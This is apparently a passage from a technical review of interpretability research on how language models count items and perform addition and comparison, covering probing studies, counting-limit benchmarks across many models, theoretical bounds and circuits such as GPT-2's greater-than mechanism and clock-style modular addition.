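In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap in probability between the wrong answer and the right one widened by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP block, 9 in the attention heads of the last layer and 8 in the last MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block. Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the right answer, but the gap also widens if the wrong answer gains probability while the right one stays the same. A gap also had to open somewhere in the model, because they selected cases in which it ends up wrong.

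Activation patching gives some causal support. Researchers copied the output of one last-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B from a prompt where the model favored the right answer into a prompt where it didn't. This made the model favor the right answer even less, by 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts.

Some information about the count may also be lost before it reaches the last layers. At the last token of the word, probes recovered the number of letters with over 80% accuracy in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was always below 80%. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and chat-trained versions showed a similar pattern.

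### Can the output step read the count?

To score a possible next token, a model multiplies its final state *h* by a row of weights that belongs to that token:

score of "5" = *w*₅ · *h*.

If the direction that represents the count is perpendicular to *w*₅, moving the state along that direction does not change the score of "5". Garcia proposes that counting fails for this reason. In Qwen3-8B, a probe recovered the number of animals with an R² above 0.99, but the absolute cosine between its direction and the rows for number tokens never exceeded 0.032. The average was 0.016, about the same as for random directions (0.013). A probe for the token the model was about to write aligned more closely with the rows, reaching 0.115.

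If the direction that encodes the count is at a right angle to the output rows for the number tokens, the count can't directly change those tokens' scores. Later layers can still read the count and write the matching number in another direction. In the hand-built circuit for the fruit list, for example, an MLP block turns an attention share of one sixth into a higher score for "5", so the share itself need not resemble the output row for "5".

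Garcia's own results show that the geometry cannot be the whole explanation. On 540 more natural passages about birds, tools, books and other things, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7% of the time, even though the average cosine was 0.015, as low as in the passages where the model usually failed.

Garcia also tried to repair the readout by retraining only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, which hold 36,864 of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters.

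| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy when it must choose a digit | Accuracy when it writes freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
| Attention weights adjusted in all layers | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The 0% has little to do with counting. On all 600 test prompts, the original model's most likely next token was a space, a line break or another non-digit token. With a limit of 15 tokens, both the original and the repaired model began to reason aloud and reached the limit before answering. When Garcia allowed the repaired model to write only digits, its accuracy returned to 59.2%.

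The 60.7% is weaker evidence for the proposed cause than it may seem, because retrained rows work much like a new probe on the final state. Their success shows that the final state distinguishes many of the counts, but not that the old rows caused the failure.

Adjusting the attention weights works better, and Garcia takes this as a sign that the original model routes the count poorly. But in a comparison that used only one random seed, the same kind of adjustment to the MLP blocks alone reached 96.0%, compared with 63.5% for the attention weights. Several changes can evidently teach the model to count these passages, so the fact that one works doesn't show what was wrong with the original model.

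### Why one fix does not work for every model

A general cause should produce similar errors in different models. Ait Hou and colleagues checked this by giving seven models the same 1,300 prompts. The prompts came in five versions, each with 20 lists for every length from 3 to 15. The versions used common English words, rare English words, words from one foreign language, words from several languages, and random strings.

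| Model | Accuracy on common words | Accuracy on random strings | Even lengths minus odd lengths | Wrong answers that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | +10 points | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | +40 points | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | +36 points | 75% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | +39 points | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | −24 points | 99% |
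| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | +24 points | 94% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | +5 points | 95% |

The fourth column compares lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with lists of 11, 13 and 15, across all five versions. The last column covers common words only.

Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten common words but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, usually answering 12. When Llama miscounted common words, its answer was almost always too low, while OLMo's errors clustered on a few mid-range numbers. Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item, so long, awkward items did not cause the errors. Part of Qwen's preference for even numbers predates chat training. On common words, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B had a gap of 47 points between even and odd lengths, and chat training widened it to 77.

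Qwen and Gemma 27B seemed to make the same error through the same mechanism. On lists of 11, 13 or 15 items that they got wrong, the logit lens showed the right final digit ahead in the middle layers and the wrong one ahead only near the end. The researchers therefore tried the same fix on both, multiplying the output of one late MLP block by −0.5. To avoid picking a layer that worked only by chance, they chose it using half of the failures and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits.

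The fix corrected 20% of the failures in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. Earlier trials had suggested rates of about 75% for Qwen 32B and 69% for Gemma, but these were misleading because they came from a small, selected sample of eight failures. Even in Qwen 32B, the fix spoiled more answers than it corrected over the full set of prompts (182 against 84).

Ait Hou and colleagues also moved the state directly from the average for the wrong answer towards the average for the right one. This corrected between 28% and 43% of the failures in the three models. In Gemma, however, accuracy on lists it had counted correctly fell from 100% to 35%.

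Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B did far better when asked to list the items in writing first, reaching 97–100% accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 items. The models can evidently count such lists, but this does not show that they already hold a finished count when they answer directly, because enumerating creates new text for them to count.

### Is the probe reading the count or the length?

The claim that the models hold the right count in the first place depends on what the probes read. In the word lists that Ait Hou and colleagues used for their probes, spaces separate the items, and the examples they give have one token per word. A list of eleven words has eleven tokens. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, so

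position of the answer = constant + number of items.

A probe that detects prompt length would therefore score as well as one that detects the number of items in the prompt. The same is true for Venkatesh's lists of apples. A control with shuffled labels cannot distinguish between the two kinds of probe.

Letter counts have a looser version of this problem, since longer words tend to contain more repeated letters. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, arguing that none are needed because no training word appears in the test. The probe therefore can't succeed by memorising words, but it could still use their length. This is a realistic concern, since the letter-count probes in *Character Information in Language Models* rarely beat a baseline that used only properties of the word.

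| Study | Examples available to the probe | What else could predict the count |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | 13 lists of one repeated word, 11 of different words | Length of the list |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | 520 lists | Length of the list |
| Datta and colleagues | 1,000 words for each count of each letter | Length of the word, in part |
| Garcia | 4,320 passages | Length and other animals vary separately from the count |

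Venkatesh's probes raise a further doubt because they had only 13 lists as examples, one for each length from 3 to 15 copies of a word. Venkatesh tested the probe on each list after fitting it on the other twelve. A list of nine apples differs by only one word from the lists of eight and ten. If the states change smoothly as a list grows, the probe can place the held-out list between those two without detecting anything specific to counting.

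Ait Hou and colleagues trained their probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted roughly 9.9 for all of them, so after rounding it was never right, at any layer. When they left out one length between 11 and 14 and trained on all the others, the probe identified the missing length more than 70% of the time. These results rule out a single straight scale for either items or position that continues past ten, but they don't show which of the two the probe reads. A curve like the count manifold in Claude 3.5 Haiku could explain both results, because a direction fitted to one part of a curve may not fit the next.

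In Qwen 32B, the probe was right on 95% of the lists that the model counted correctly and on 85% of those that it got wrong. If the model built its answer from the quantity that the probe reads, an imprecise reading should usually come with a wrong answer, and the two figures should be further apart. A readout failure would produce this weak connection between the probe's errors and the model's, but so would a probe that reads a length the model never uses.

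Garcia's passages are the best answer to this objection among the text studies. They combine every count with several passage lengths, spacings and numbers of distracting animals, such as dogs in a question about cats. A probe that used only passage length or the total number of animals would do badly. With shuffled labels, R² fell from 0.990 to −0.042, so the probe had not simply memorised the examples either.

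Some of Garcia's probes read an average over the tokens that name the animals in question, which the researcher had already located. Their R² was 0.977 at the first layer tested. Probes at the last token of the prompt, which didn't have this advantage, also reached 0.99 from an early layer onwards. This is good evidence that a count, and not just a length, can be decoded for these passages, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that count. Garcia raised accuracy to 98.7% by forcing the output to match the probe's digit, but that only shows how good the probe is.

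### The same doubt about images

In pictures, dark area plays the same role as length. If every dot is the same size, the dark area grows in proportion to the number of dots, so a probe can estimate the count from the area. An earlier study by Alghisi and colleagues had traced miscounts to the last layer of vision-language models. *Counting Circuits* objects that probes can read the count from simple images with over 99% accuracy before the model processes them, but its main text doesn't describe an experiment behind that figure.

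The objection also applies to *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026), which used images of one to nine objects of a fixed size on a white background. The researchers trained one set of probes on the true count and another on the answers of four vision-language models. They then scored how closely the two sets' directions aligned, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same). The score was close to 0 for nonlinear probes and higher, though still limited, for linear ones. Nonlinear probes can differ for reasons unrelated to the model, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a readout failure.

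Their main reply to such doubts is an intervention. They changed the state *x* at one layer to

new *x* = *x* + α · RMS(*x*) · *d*,

where α sets the strength, RMS(*x*) is the typical size of the numbers in *x*, and *d* is a direction of length 1 that points from the probe's weights for the model's answer to its weights for the true count. Over a broad range of strengths, this raised accuracy on all four synthetic sets of images, while random directions lowered it. The probe's directions therefore do affect the answer. But the researchers used the true count to choose each direction, so the improvement does not show that the model had that count available.

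In a second experiment, El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a detector to predict from the model's internal states whether its answer was wrong, and asked the model again only when the detector flagged an error. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points and doesn't require the right answer at the time of use. The method is useful in practice, but the detector can work without any information about the count. If a model often fails on crowded images, for example, the detector can predict errors by recognising that an image is crowded.

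*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* uses distractors to address the problem of area. The researchers trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones on pictures of Go boards that also had varying numbers of white stones. Their probe judged whether each square of the board held a black stone. Adding up these judgements gave the right total even for 120 stones, while the model's own answers failed above 49.

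In this experiment, the researchers added up the probe's judgements themselves. A probe that labelled each word in the fruit list as a fruit or not would also give five if someone added up the labels, even if the model had never formed a total. The experiment does show that the model distinguishes the stones, which rules out poor vision as the cause of its errors. Probing Qwen3-VL-32B, a large pretrained model, on smaller boards gave a similar result. The summed judgements were off by less than 0.1 stones on average, although the model's answers became unreliable above about five stones.

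Two other experiments give more direct evidence about whether the model holds a total. When the researchers masked the states of one to five detected stones, the small model's answer fell by exactly the number masked. This is strong evidence that it uses those states, but the test covered only boards within its training range, where it already counted correctly. The researchers also asked the model whether a board had as many black stones as a text had copies of a certain character. For much of the range from 50 to 99, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it could not name any of these quantities from a picture. To do this, it must have had at least a rough measure of how many stones there were.

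### Separating the count from the length

The cleanest control for text would use lists in which the number of target words and the total number of words vary independently. For example, "apple" might appear four times in a list of ten words, nine times in another list of ten, and nine times in a list of fifteen. The apples would be placed at random, so that the count could not be inferred from the position of the last "apple".

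Venkatesh's materials already include one such list, with nine apples and a banana. All five models miscounted it when spaces separated the words. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list. When Venkatesh moved the banana through all ten positions, this model answered 10 in seven of them. Even a model that passes the test with ten apples may therefore be reporting something close to length. Venkatesh fitted no probe on the banana list, but it would be simple to apply the existing probe to it. A reading of nine would favor the count and a reading of ten the length, although one list would not be enough to decide.

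When every item in a list is included in the count, as in the lists of Ait Hou and colleagues, researchers can vary the number of tokens per item instead. One of these lists contains eleven random strings and has 49 tokens. A probe fitted on one-token words should still give eleven for this list if it responds to items rather than tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues mention a transfer test of this kind among their methods for Qwen 32B, but report no figure for it with their main results.

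A probe that passed would show that the count is decodable. Researchers could then test whether the model uses the count by shifting the model's state along the probe's direction by the equivalent of one more item. They would keep the text and its length the same and would not use the right answer to set the shift. If the model uses the count, its answer should rise by one, including on lists that it normally gets wrong.

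## How far does a model's counting reach before it breaks down?

Few of the text lists in the readout studies had more than 20 items. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan lengthened the list until each model failed. The list was one repeated letter ("a, a, a, …"), and the model had to reply with a single number, without tools such as code. All 126 model variants they tested lost count at lengths far below the longest text they can accept. Dai and Fan concluded that a model uses up a finite stock of count-like internal states, like a person counting on fingers, and then guesses. In their view, it doesn't apply a general rule of adding one for each item.

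Dai and Fan tested 205 models for the November revision, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), and added experiments on the internals of six open models. The new results confirm that exact counting has a limit that varies by model, but they weaken several conclusions from the May version.

### Measuring the limit

The May study calls its measure Stable Counting Capacity. The test starts at a length *L* of 32 and gives the model 16 lists whose lengths vary randomly between 0.8*L* and 1.2*L*. It then computes

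error = average of |answer − true count| / *L*.

If the error is below 5%, the test moves on to longer lists. Otherwise it searches for the limit between the longest length passed and the shortest length failed. In a supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, Dai and Fan calculate that a model giving the same number every time would be off by about 10% on average, even with the best choice of number, and would pass only about 0.025% of the time.

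However, a model can pass with a good estimate. At a length of 1,000, a model that was always 40 too low would have an error of only 4%. The November test therefore accepts only exact answers. It tries each length once, starting from 1, and finds the boundary that best separates mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones.

| Model | May: error below 5% | November: mostly exact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 |
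| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 352 | 518 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 27 |

Most of Claude Opus 4's counting range in May apparently consisted of close estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the stricter of the two tests, so they must differ in more than tolerance.

The median limit in November was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. Newer models do not always count further. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618, but its successors Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 reached only 158, 133 and 179. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and GPT-5.6 Sol 94. Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20–30%, so small gaps between models mean little.

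### What happens past the limit

In the May study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave exact answers up to its limit and then jumped to numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Across all models, wrong answers clustered on multiples of 10 and 100, with 500 the most common. Dai and Fan argue that if a model were making ever rougher estimates, its errors would grow gradually. They take a sudden jump to mean that the model had an exact count and lost it.

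The November results show a less abrupt decline. The researchers tested ten models five more times each, and accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over 26 items, or about a tenth of the model's limit. Some wrong answers also preserved part of the count. In one test, 32 of the 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made past its limit were exactly 100 too low. When asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 trials on lists of up to 479 items. This model reasons before it answers, so it may have counted in groups and dropped a block of 100. Running out of states would not explain why the last digit was still right.

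Reasoning did not generally extend the limit. The median change was zero across the 77 models that the researchers tested with and without it. Identical letters give a model nothing to search for as it writes its list, unlike the records in a long document. In 434 of 697 wrong answers with visible reasoning, the final number did not follow from what the model had written. In other cases, the model copied out the list and counted the copy, even after it no longer matched the original.

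### Changing the symbol or the separator

The May study found that changing the letter or the separator could shift a model's counting limit even when the number of tokens hardly changed, whereas a model with one abstract counter should count any symbol equally far. In November, Dai and Fan tried 11 formats on 16 models. The table gives some of the limits.

| Model | a, a, a | α, α, α | 汉, 汉, 汉 | a a a | a§a§a |
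|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 128 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 32 | 11 | 17 |

Differences in tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation in limits within a model. Models that counted far in one format tended to count far in the others. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the limits (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between formats for 6%. The rest is random variation and effects specific to one model and format, such as Sonnet's trouble with "§".

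These results rule out a counter that works equally well on every input, but they are consistent with a shared counter that depends on an earlier step to pick out the items, if that step works better for some symbols than others.

The May study also gave models a harder task, counting records whose key matched the innermost item of a nested path. GPT-5.4 reached 416 matches, while seven other OpenAI models failed at about 32. The researchers took this as a sign that the limit extends beyond repeated symbols. But the share of matches was always about two thirds, and the example records are numbered in sequence (R000, R001). A model could therefore have estimated the number of matches from the last record's number and that share, and such an estimate might pass with a 5% tolerance.

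### Counting during a second task

Dai and Fan tested whether counting shares resources with other work by asking GPT-5.4-mini to count between 32 and 96 symbols and answer an unrelated question in the same reply. Its counting errors rose more with reasoning and coding questions than with irrelevant code of the same length. Counting a second symbol interfered less than those questions did. The researchers proposed that counting and problem-solving compete for one limited resource. If the model had a stock of states reserved for counting, a second count should have used it up fastest.

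The November experiments used other models and tasks, and repeated each condition five times. In the first round of tests, applying a rule to a row of digits had seemed to cut the limits of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to 64% and 72% of normal. Over five repetitions, the averages were 108% and 92%. The only clear effect was that Claude Sonnet 5's limit fell to 67% when it also had to follow a chain of words, each pointing to the next. A grid task lowered Gemini's limit to 81%, but an undemanding text of similar length lowered it to 91%, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The evidence for a shared resource is therefore weak.

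### Inside Gemma 3 27B

A model might lose the count as it reads the list, or keep the count but fail to turn it into an answer. To distinguish the two, Dai and Fan examined Google's 62-layer Gemma 3 27B. The model first miscounted at 27 items. On longer lists it kept giving the same few answers, such as 60 and, for still longer lists, 100.

Using lists that the model had counted correctly, researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that tracked the count at the last token before the answer. In all four layers they examined, the position along this direction rose steadily with the count, but the pattern disappeared where the model began to fail. The correct number's lead over other numbers also shrank near the limit and could become negative. They concluded that the model no longer held the count in a usable form.

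The signal's disappearance is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has lost the count. The direction was fitted only to successful runs, so it had to extrapolate from the length at which the model began to fail. As with the probe that Ait Hou and colleagues fitted to short lists, the signal could disappear while the count remains if the model represents the count along a curve.

Activation patching gave clearer results. The researchers took a list of ten items and replaced some of the model's internal states with states from lists of 1 to 26 items. Replacing the state of the final token changed the answer only in late layers, from about layer 51. Replacing the states of the items had a stronger effect, mainly around layer 31. To fit a list of 20 into ten positions, the researchers blended neighboring states, so the patch preserved the overall progression but not each step. The results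 suggest that the model builds up the count across the items in its middle layers and later passes it to the final token.

The researchers also tried to correct failed counts by moving the final token's state to where a straight line would place the right number. In 40 trials this did not reliably restore the right answer, so the model probably needs more than that one direction. They also found no single learned feature that rose steadily with the count. The features most closely related to the count rose and fell over different ranges. When the researchers changed the symbol or separator, some broad directions for progress through the list remained, but a different combination of features became active. They ranked these features by correlation, so the comparison does not establish which ones the model uses.

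In November Dai and Fan examined six other open models and found that part of the signal remains past the limit. In five of them, the readout from the earliest layer tested still rose by 0.3 to 0.5 for each item added just past the limit, but the readout from the last layer fell in all six. The remaining signal was rough, and no readout gave the exact count in more than 11% of cases.

The same study also tested mixed lists, in which the number of target symbols and the total length varied independently. Several readout studies lacked this control. The directions for reading out the two quantities were nearly perpendicular, so the count probe was not simply measuring length. The probe came within one of the right number in 43–86% of trials, depending on the model, but was exact in only 19–29%. The models' own answers were exact in 10–48% of trials, even though all the counts were well within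 the models' limits for identical symbols. A probe fitted to lists of identical symbols did not work on the mixed lists.

### A finite stock of states or a rule with limits?

Another November experiment tested whether a model working within its limit keeps a running count or recounts the text. The researchers replaced the model's internal states for the last 8 to 12 items in one list with those from another list, then added new items. If the first list has 12 items, the second has 20, and five more follow, a model that continues from the transplanted count should answer 25, while one that recounts the text should answer 17. Gemma 4 26B gave exactly the answer predicted by the transplanted count in 9 of 20 cases. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did so in 10 of 13 cases, and the larger gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. As a control, the researchers also put a list's own states back, which changed nothing.

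Such a model can continue from a count that the text does not support, so it is not just matching a whole list to a memorised answer. It could be applying a general rule of adding one, but it could equally have learned a series of states in which each leads to the next, as when a person counts on their fingers. Both would produce the same results until the series ends.

A model's failure on long lists does not settle whether it can count, because people have limits too. Someone counting 500 identical marks by eye, without pointing or writing anything down, could easily lose their place and still understand the rule. A person may notice the lapse and start again, whereas the models usually just gave a number. This makes the models less reliable, but it is not evidence about which procedure produced their correct answers on shorter lists.

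Limited numerical precision could also make a general procedure fail. For example, if a model reads the count from an attention weight of 1/(*n* + 1), the weights for 400 and 401 items both round to 0.00249. Limited precision alone would first cause small errors, so it doesn't explain the jumps to round numbers. But a model might output a familiar number once neighboring counts become hard to tell apart. Dai and Fan list precision, position encoding and the lack of a state carried from token to token among the possible causes, and say that no single mechanism yet explains the failure.

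Training may also limit how far a model can count. A model that has rarely had to count hundreds of identical items may not have learned to do so, even if its design would allow it. The drop from 618 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 158 in Opus 4.7 is consistent with a change in training, although Anthropic may have changed other things.

The evidence least supports the broader May claim that models cannot reliably follow rules over many steps. In November, Claude Sonnet 5, which lost count at 89 identical letters, followed chains of up to 299 words and kept a running total through at least 320 changes. In the chain and running-total tasks, a model can write down each intermediate value and match it to a distinct line of the input. The failure is therefore specific to quantities that the model can't tie to a place in the text. The November study hypothesizes that models have a limited capacity for tracking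 such quantities.

### What theory says about longer inputs

Mathematical results on counting depend on assumptions about the network. Yehudai and colleagues studied how a transformer could count the earlier occurrences of the last token in a text. One method gives each token in the vocabulary a direction perpendicular to all the others. Equal attention to all tokens in the text then produces a histogram, from which an MLP block can extract the count. The method needs at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of dimensions, the directions overlap, and for some texts of *n* tokens the error is at least proportional to √*n*.

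They also prove a bound that covers any method, provided that the weights are bounded:

error ≥ *N*/2 − (*H* K₁ K₂)^*L* × R / (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1).

*N* is the number of copies of a token, *m* is the vocabulary size and *d* is the number of dimensions. R is the maximum length of a token's vector, and K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention heads and MLP blocks can amplify differences in a network with *L* layers of *H* heads. The proof uses two texts that end in the same token. One begins with *N* copies of that token, and the other begins with *N* copies of a different token whose vector is very similar. The right answers differ by *N*, so a network that cannot amplify the small difference between the vectors must be wrong by about *N*/2 on at least one of the texts.

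The bound is weak for a model of realistic size. With 250,000 tokens, 5,000 dimensions, R = 1 and no amplification, it guarantees an error only when *N* exceeds about 800. Dozens of layers can amplify differences so much that the bound no longer guarantees an error at any practical length. The theorem concerns similar tokens that the model might confuse, so it doesn't explain why Gemma fails at 27 copies of the same letter.

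*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) also points out that a model that uses each layer to add one to a counter can count only about as high as its number of layers, or a fixed multiple of that number. Depth does not appear to set the limits in practice. In the November tests of open models answering immediately, Gemma 4 26B, which has 30 layers, reached 75 items, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80, reached only 32.

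*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can test any condition built from polynomial inequalities in the token counts, such as whether the square of the number of *a*'s exceeds the number of *b*'s. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not produce them. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 400, the error rose sharply as soon as the length exceeded 50.

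Chang and Bisk found that a network's design affects how well its counting extends to longer inputs. Traditional recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state forward, extended their counting easily. Transformers did so only with suitable position encodings, and modern recurrent designs mostly did worse than traditional ones. A recurrent network can apply the same update at each item, whereas a transformer has to learn a parallel procedure that still works at positions absent from its training data.

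Training data may also matter. Yehudai and colleagues tested four small pretrained models and found that Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini counted long sequences much better than Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They attribute the advantage to more training on code, mathematics and synthetic exercises, but the models also differ in other ways. All four became less accurate as sequences grew longer.

### Counting dots and counting with code

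A model's limit also depends on whether it counts text or objects in an image. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) estimates that Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro can each count up to about 150 dots exactly, well below the 352 and 518 letters they could count in text. Beyond that range, both models undercounted. The estimates for dots are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 100–200 for Flash and 50–200 for Pro. Both models could reason before they answered.

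The letter-counting results don't apply to a model that can run a program on the original text. One line of code can split a list at its commas and count the parts exactly, and Yehudai and colleagues recommend leaving counting to such tools. A correct answer obtained this way doesn't show that the model has a circuit for counting.

Code gives the right answer only if it receives the right list. In November Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the list exactly into a tool call, without counting anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items correctly and then began to leave out 50 to 200 at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 correctly, far beyond its counting limit of 89, but on longer lists it added as many as 475 extra items. A program counting these faulty copies would have returned the wrong number for the original list. Giving the program direct access to the stored text avoids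 the problem.

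## How do models add and compare numbers?

Unlike counting, addition and comparison start from numbers stated in the prompt, so researchers can fix the inputs exactly and test every combination. In 2023, one group located a circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 Small, and another worked out how a small network trained only on addition produces its answers. Studies of larger models have since described addition as a rotation, as a collection of rules of thumb, and as two parallel calculations.

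### A circuit for "greater than"

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model has to complete with two digits. Any number above 32 is valid. They subtracted the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones, giving a score between −100 and 100 percentage points. GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7.

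To find the parts responsible, they used path patching with a second set of sentences in which the war always began in a year ending in 01. A component that receives 01 instead of 32 should start to favor impossible answers such as 1715. They found seven attention heads and the MLP blocks of the last four layers. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the MLP blocks make the comparison. According to the logit lens, two of the blocks raise the scores of the years after the start year, and the last block mainly favors the first 50 or so of those years. Each neuron favors a fixed pattern of years, more or less strongly depending on the start year. The ten most important neurons in one block together roughly compute "greater than", though no single neuron does so alone.

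When the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the measure fell only from 81.7 to 72.7. With the two inputs swapped, it fell to −36.6.

Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance when the sentence said that something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% when the numbers were prices. For a rising list of years it recovered 67.8%, or 90.3% after they added another MLP block and two more heads. But GPT-2 also used the circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and wrongly predicted years after 32. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model used other components and repeated 32. The circuit seems to respond to certain kinds of sentence, whether or not they call for a larger number. Hanna and colleagues place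 it between memorization and general mathematical ability, since the MLP blocks could hold a memorized list of later years for each start year.

The interpretability company Goodfire returned to this task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some of the most influential features favored large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Others were very narrow, with one affecting the answer only for start years between 6 and 14 and another only for 11. Other features favored multiples of five, or favored even numbers after an odd start year.

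The narrow features make the comparison look more like a collection of special cases than the 2023 study suggested. However, Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which favors features that respond to 11. It also measured each feature's contribution in isolation, without switching any off in GPT-2, and the texts that activated a feature most strongly did not always match its measured effect on the years.

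### Adding on a clock

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, in which numbers start again after 12. It can be done by adding angles on a clock face, where each number *a* is at an angle of 30° × *a*. To add 8 and 6, we add 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. The number at 60° is 2, so the answer is 2.

A network can do the same with coordinates. It stores each number as a point on a circle, (cos *x*, sin *x*), and combines two points with the identities

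cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

For 8 + 6, these give

cos = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5

sin = (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866,

which is the point at 60°. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

score of *c* = cos(60° − 30° × *c*).

The score is 1 for *c* = 2, about 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

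In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this procedure in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network memorized those pairs first, and it took about 10,000 passes through them to answer nearly all the others correctly.

A single circle would be a poor guide with 113 numbers, because the right answer would score 1 and its neighbors 0.998. The network uses five circles, on which each step from one number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 1/113 of a turn. It adds up the scores:

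score of *c* = Σ α_k cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

With equal weights α_k, the five waves sum to 5 at the right answer but about −2 at the numbers on either side of it.

This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. These results are unusually strong evidence of a complete procedure in this small network, and the procedure works for pairs it never saw in training.

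### The clock and the pizza

The clock method has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it copies by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59, including one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. That network also arranged the numbers in circles but appeared to add them differently.

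This second method averages the two points. In the modulo 12 example, the midpoint between 8 (at 240°) and 6 (at 180°) lies in the direction of 210°. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the midpoint is at 30°, on the opposite side of the same line through the center. The midpoint of every pair that sums to 2 lies on that line, and each other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line nearest the midpoint.

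The distance of the midpoint from the center depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

distance = |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)|.

Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have the center as their midpoint, whatever their sum. This is true of 1 and 7, which add to 8, and of 2 and 8, which add to 10. A pizza network should therefore be less confident on such pairs, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on how far apart the numbers are.

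The network with fixed attention showed this weakness. For each of three circles tested separately, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. The network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Researchers now dispute whether these are really two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits by grouping all the neurons that contribute to one representation and studying the shape they form. They conclude that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a shared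 algorithm, at a more abstract level. The two kinds of network can combine a pair of numbers differently and still share the broader plan of finding the sum on several circles and pooling the results. Studies of large models raise the same question about what counts as one algorithm.

### Numbers on a helix

Large language models learn addition from ordinary text, where most sums are not modular. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

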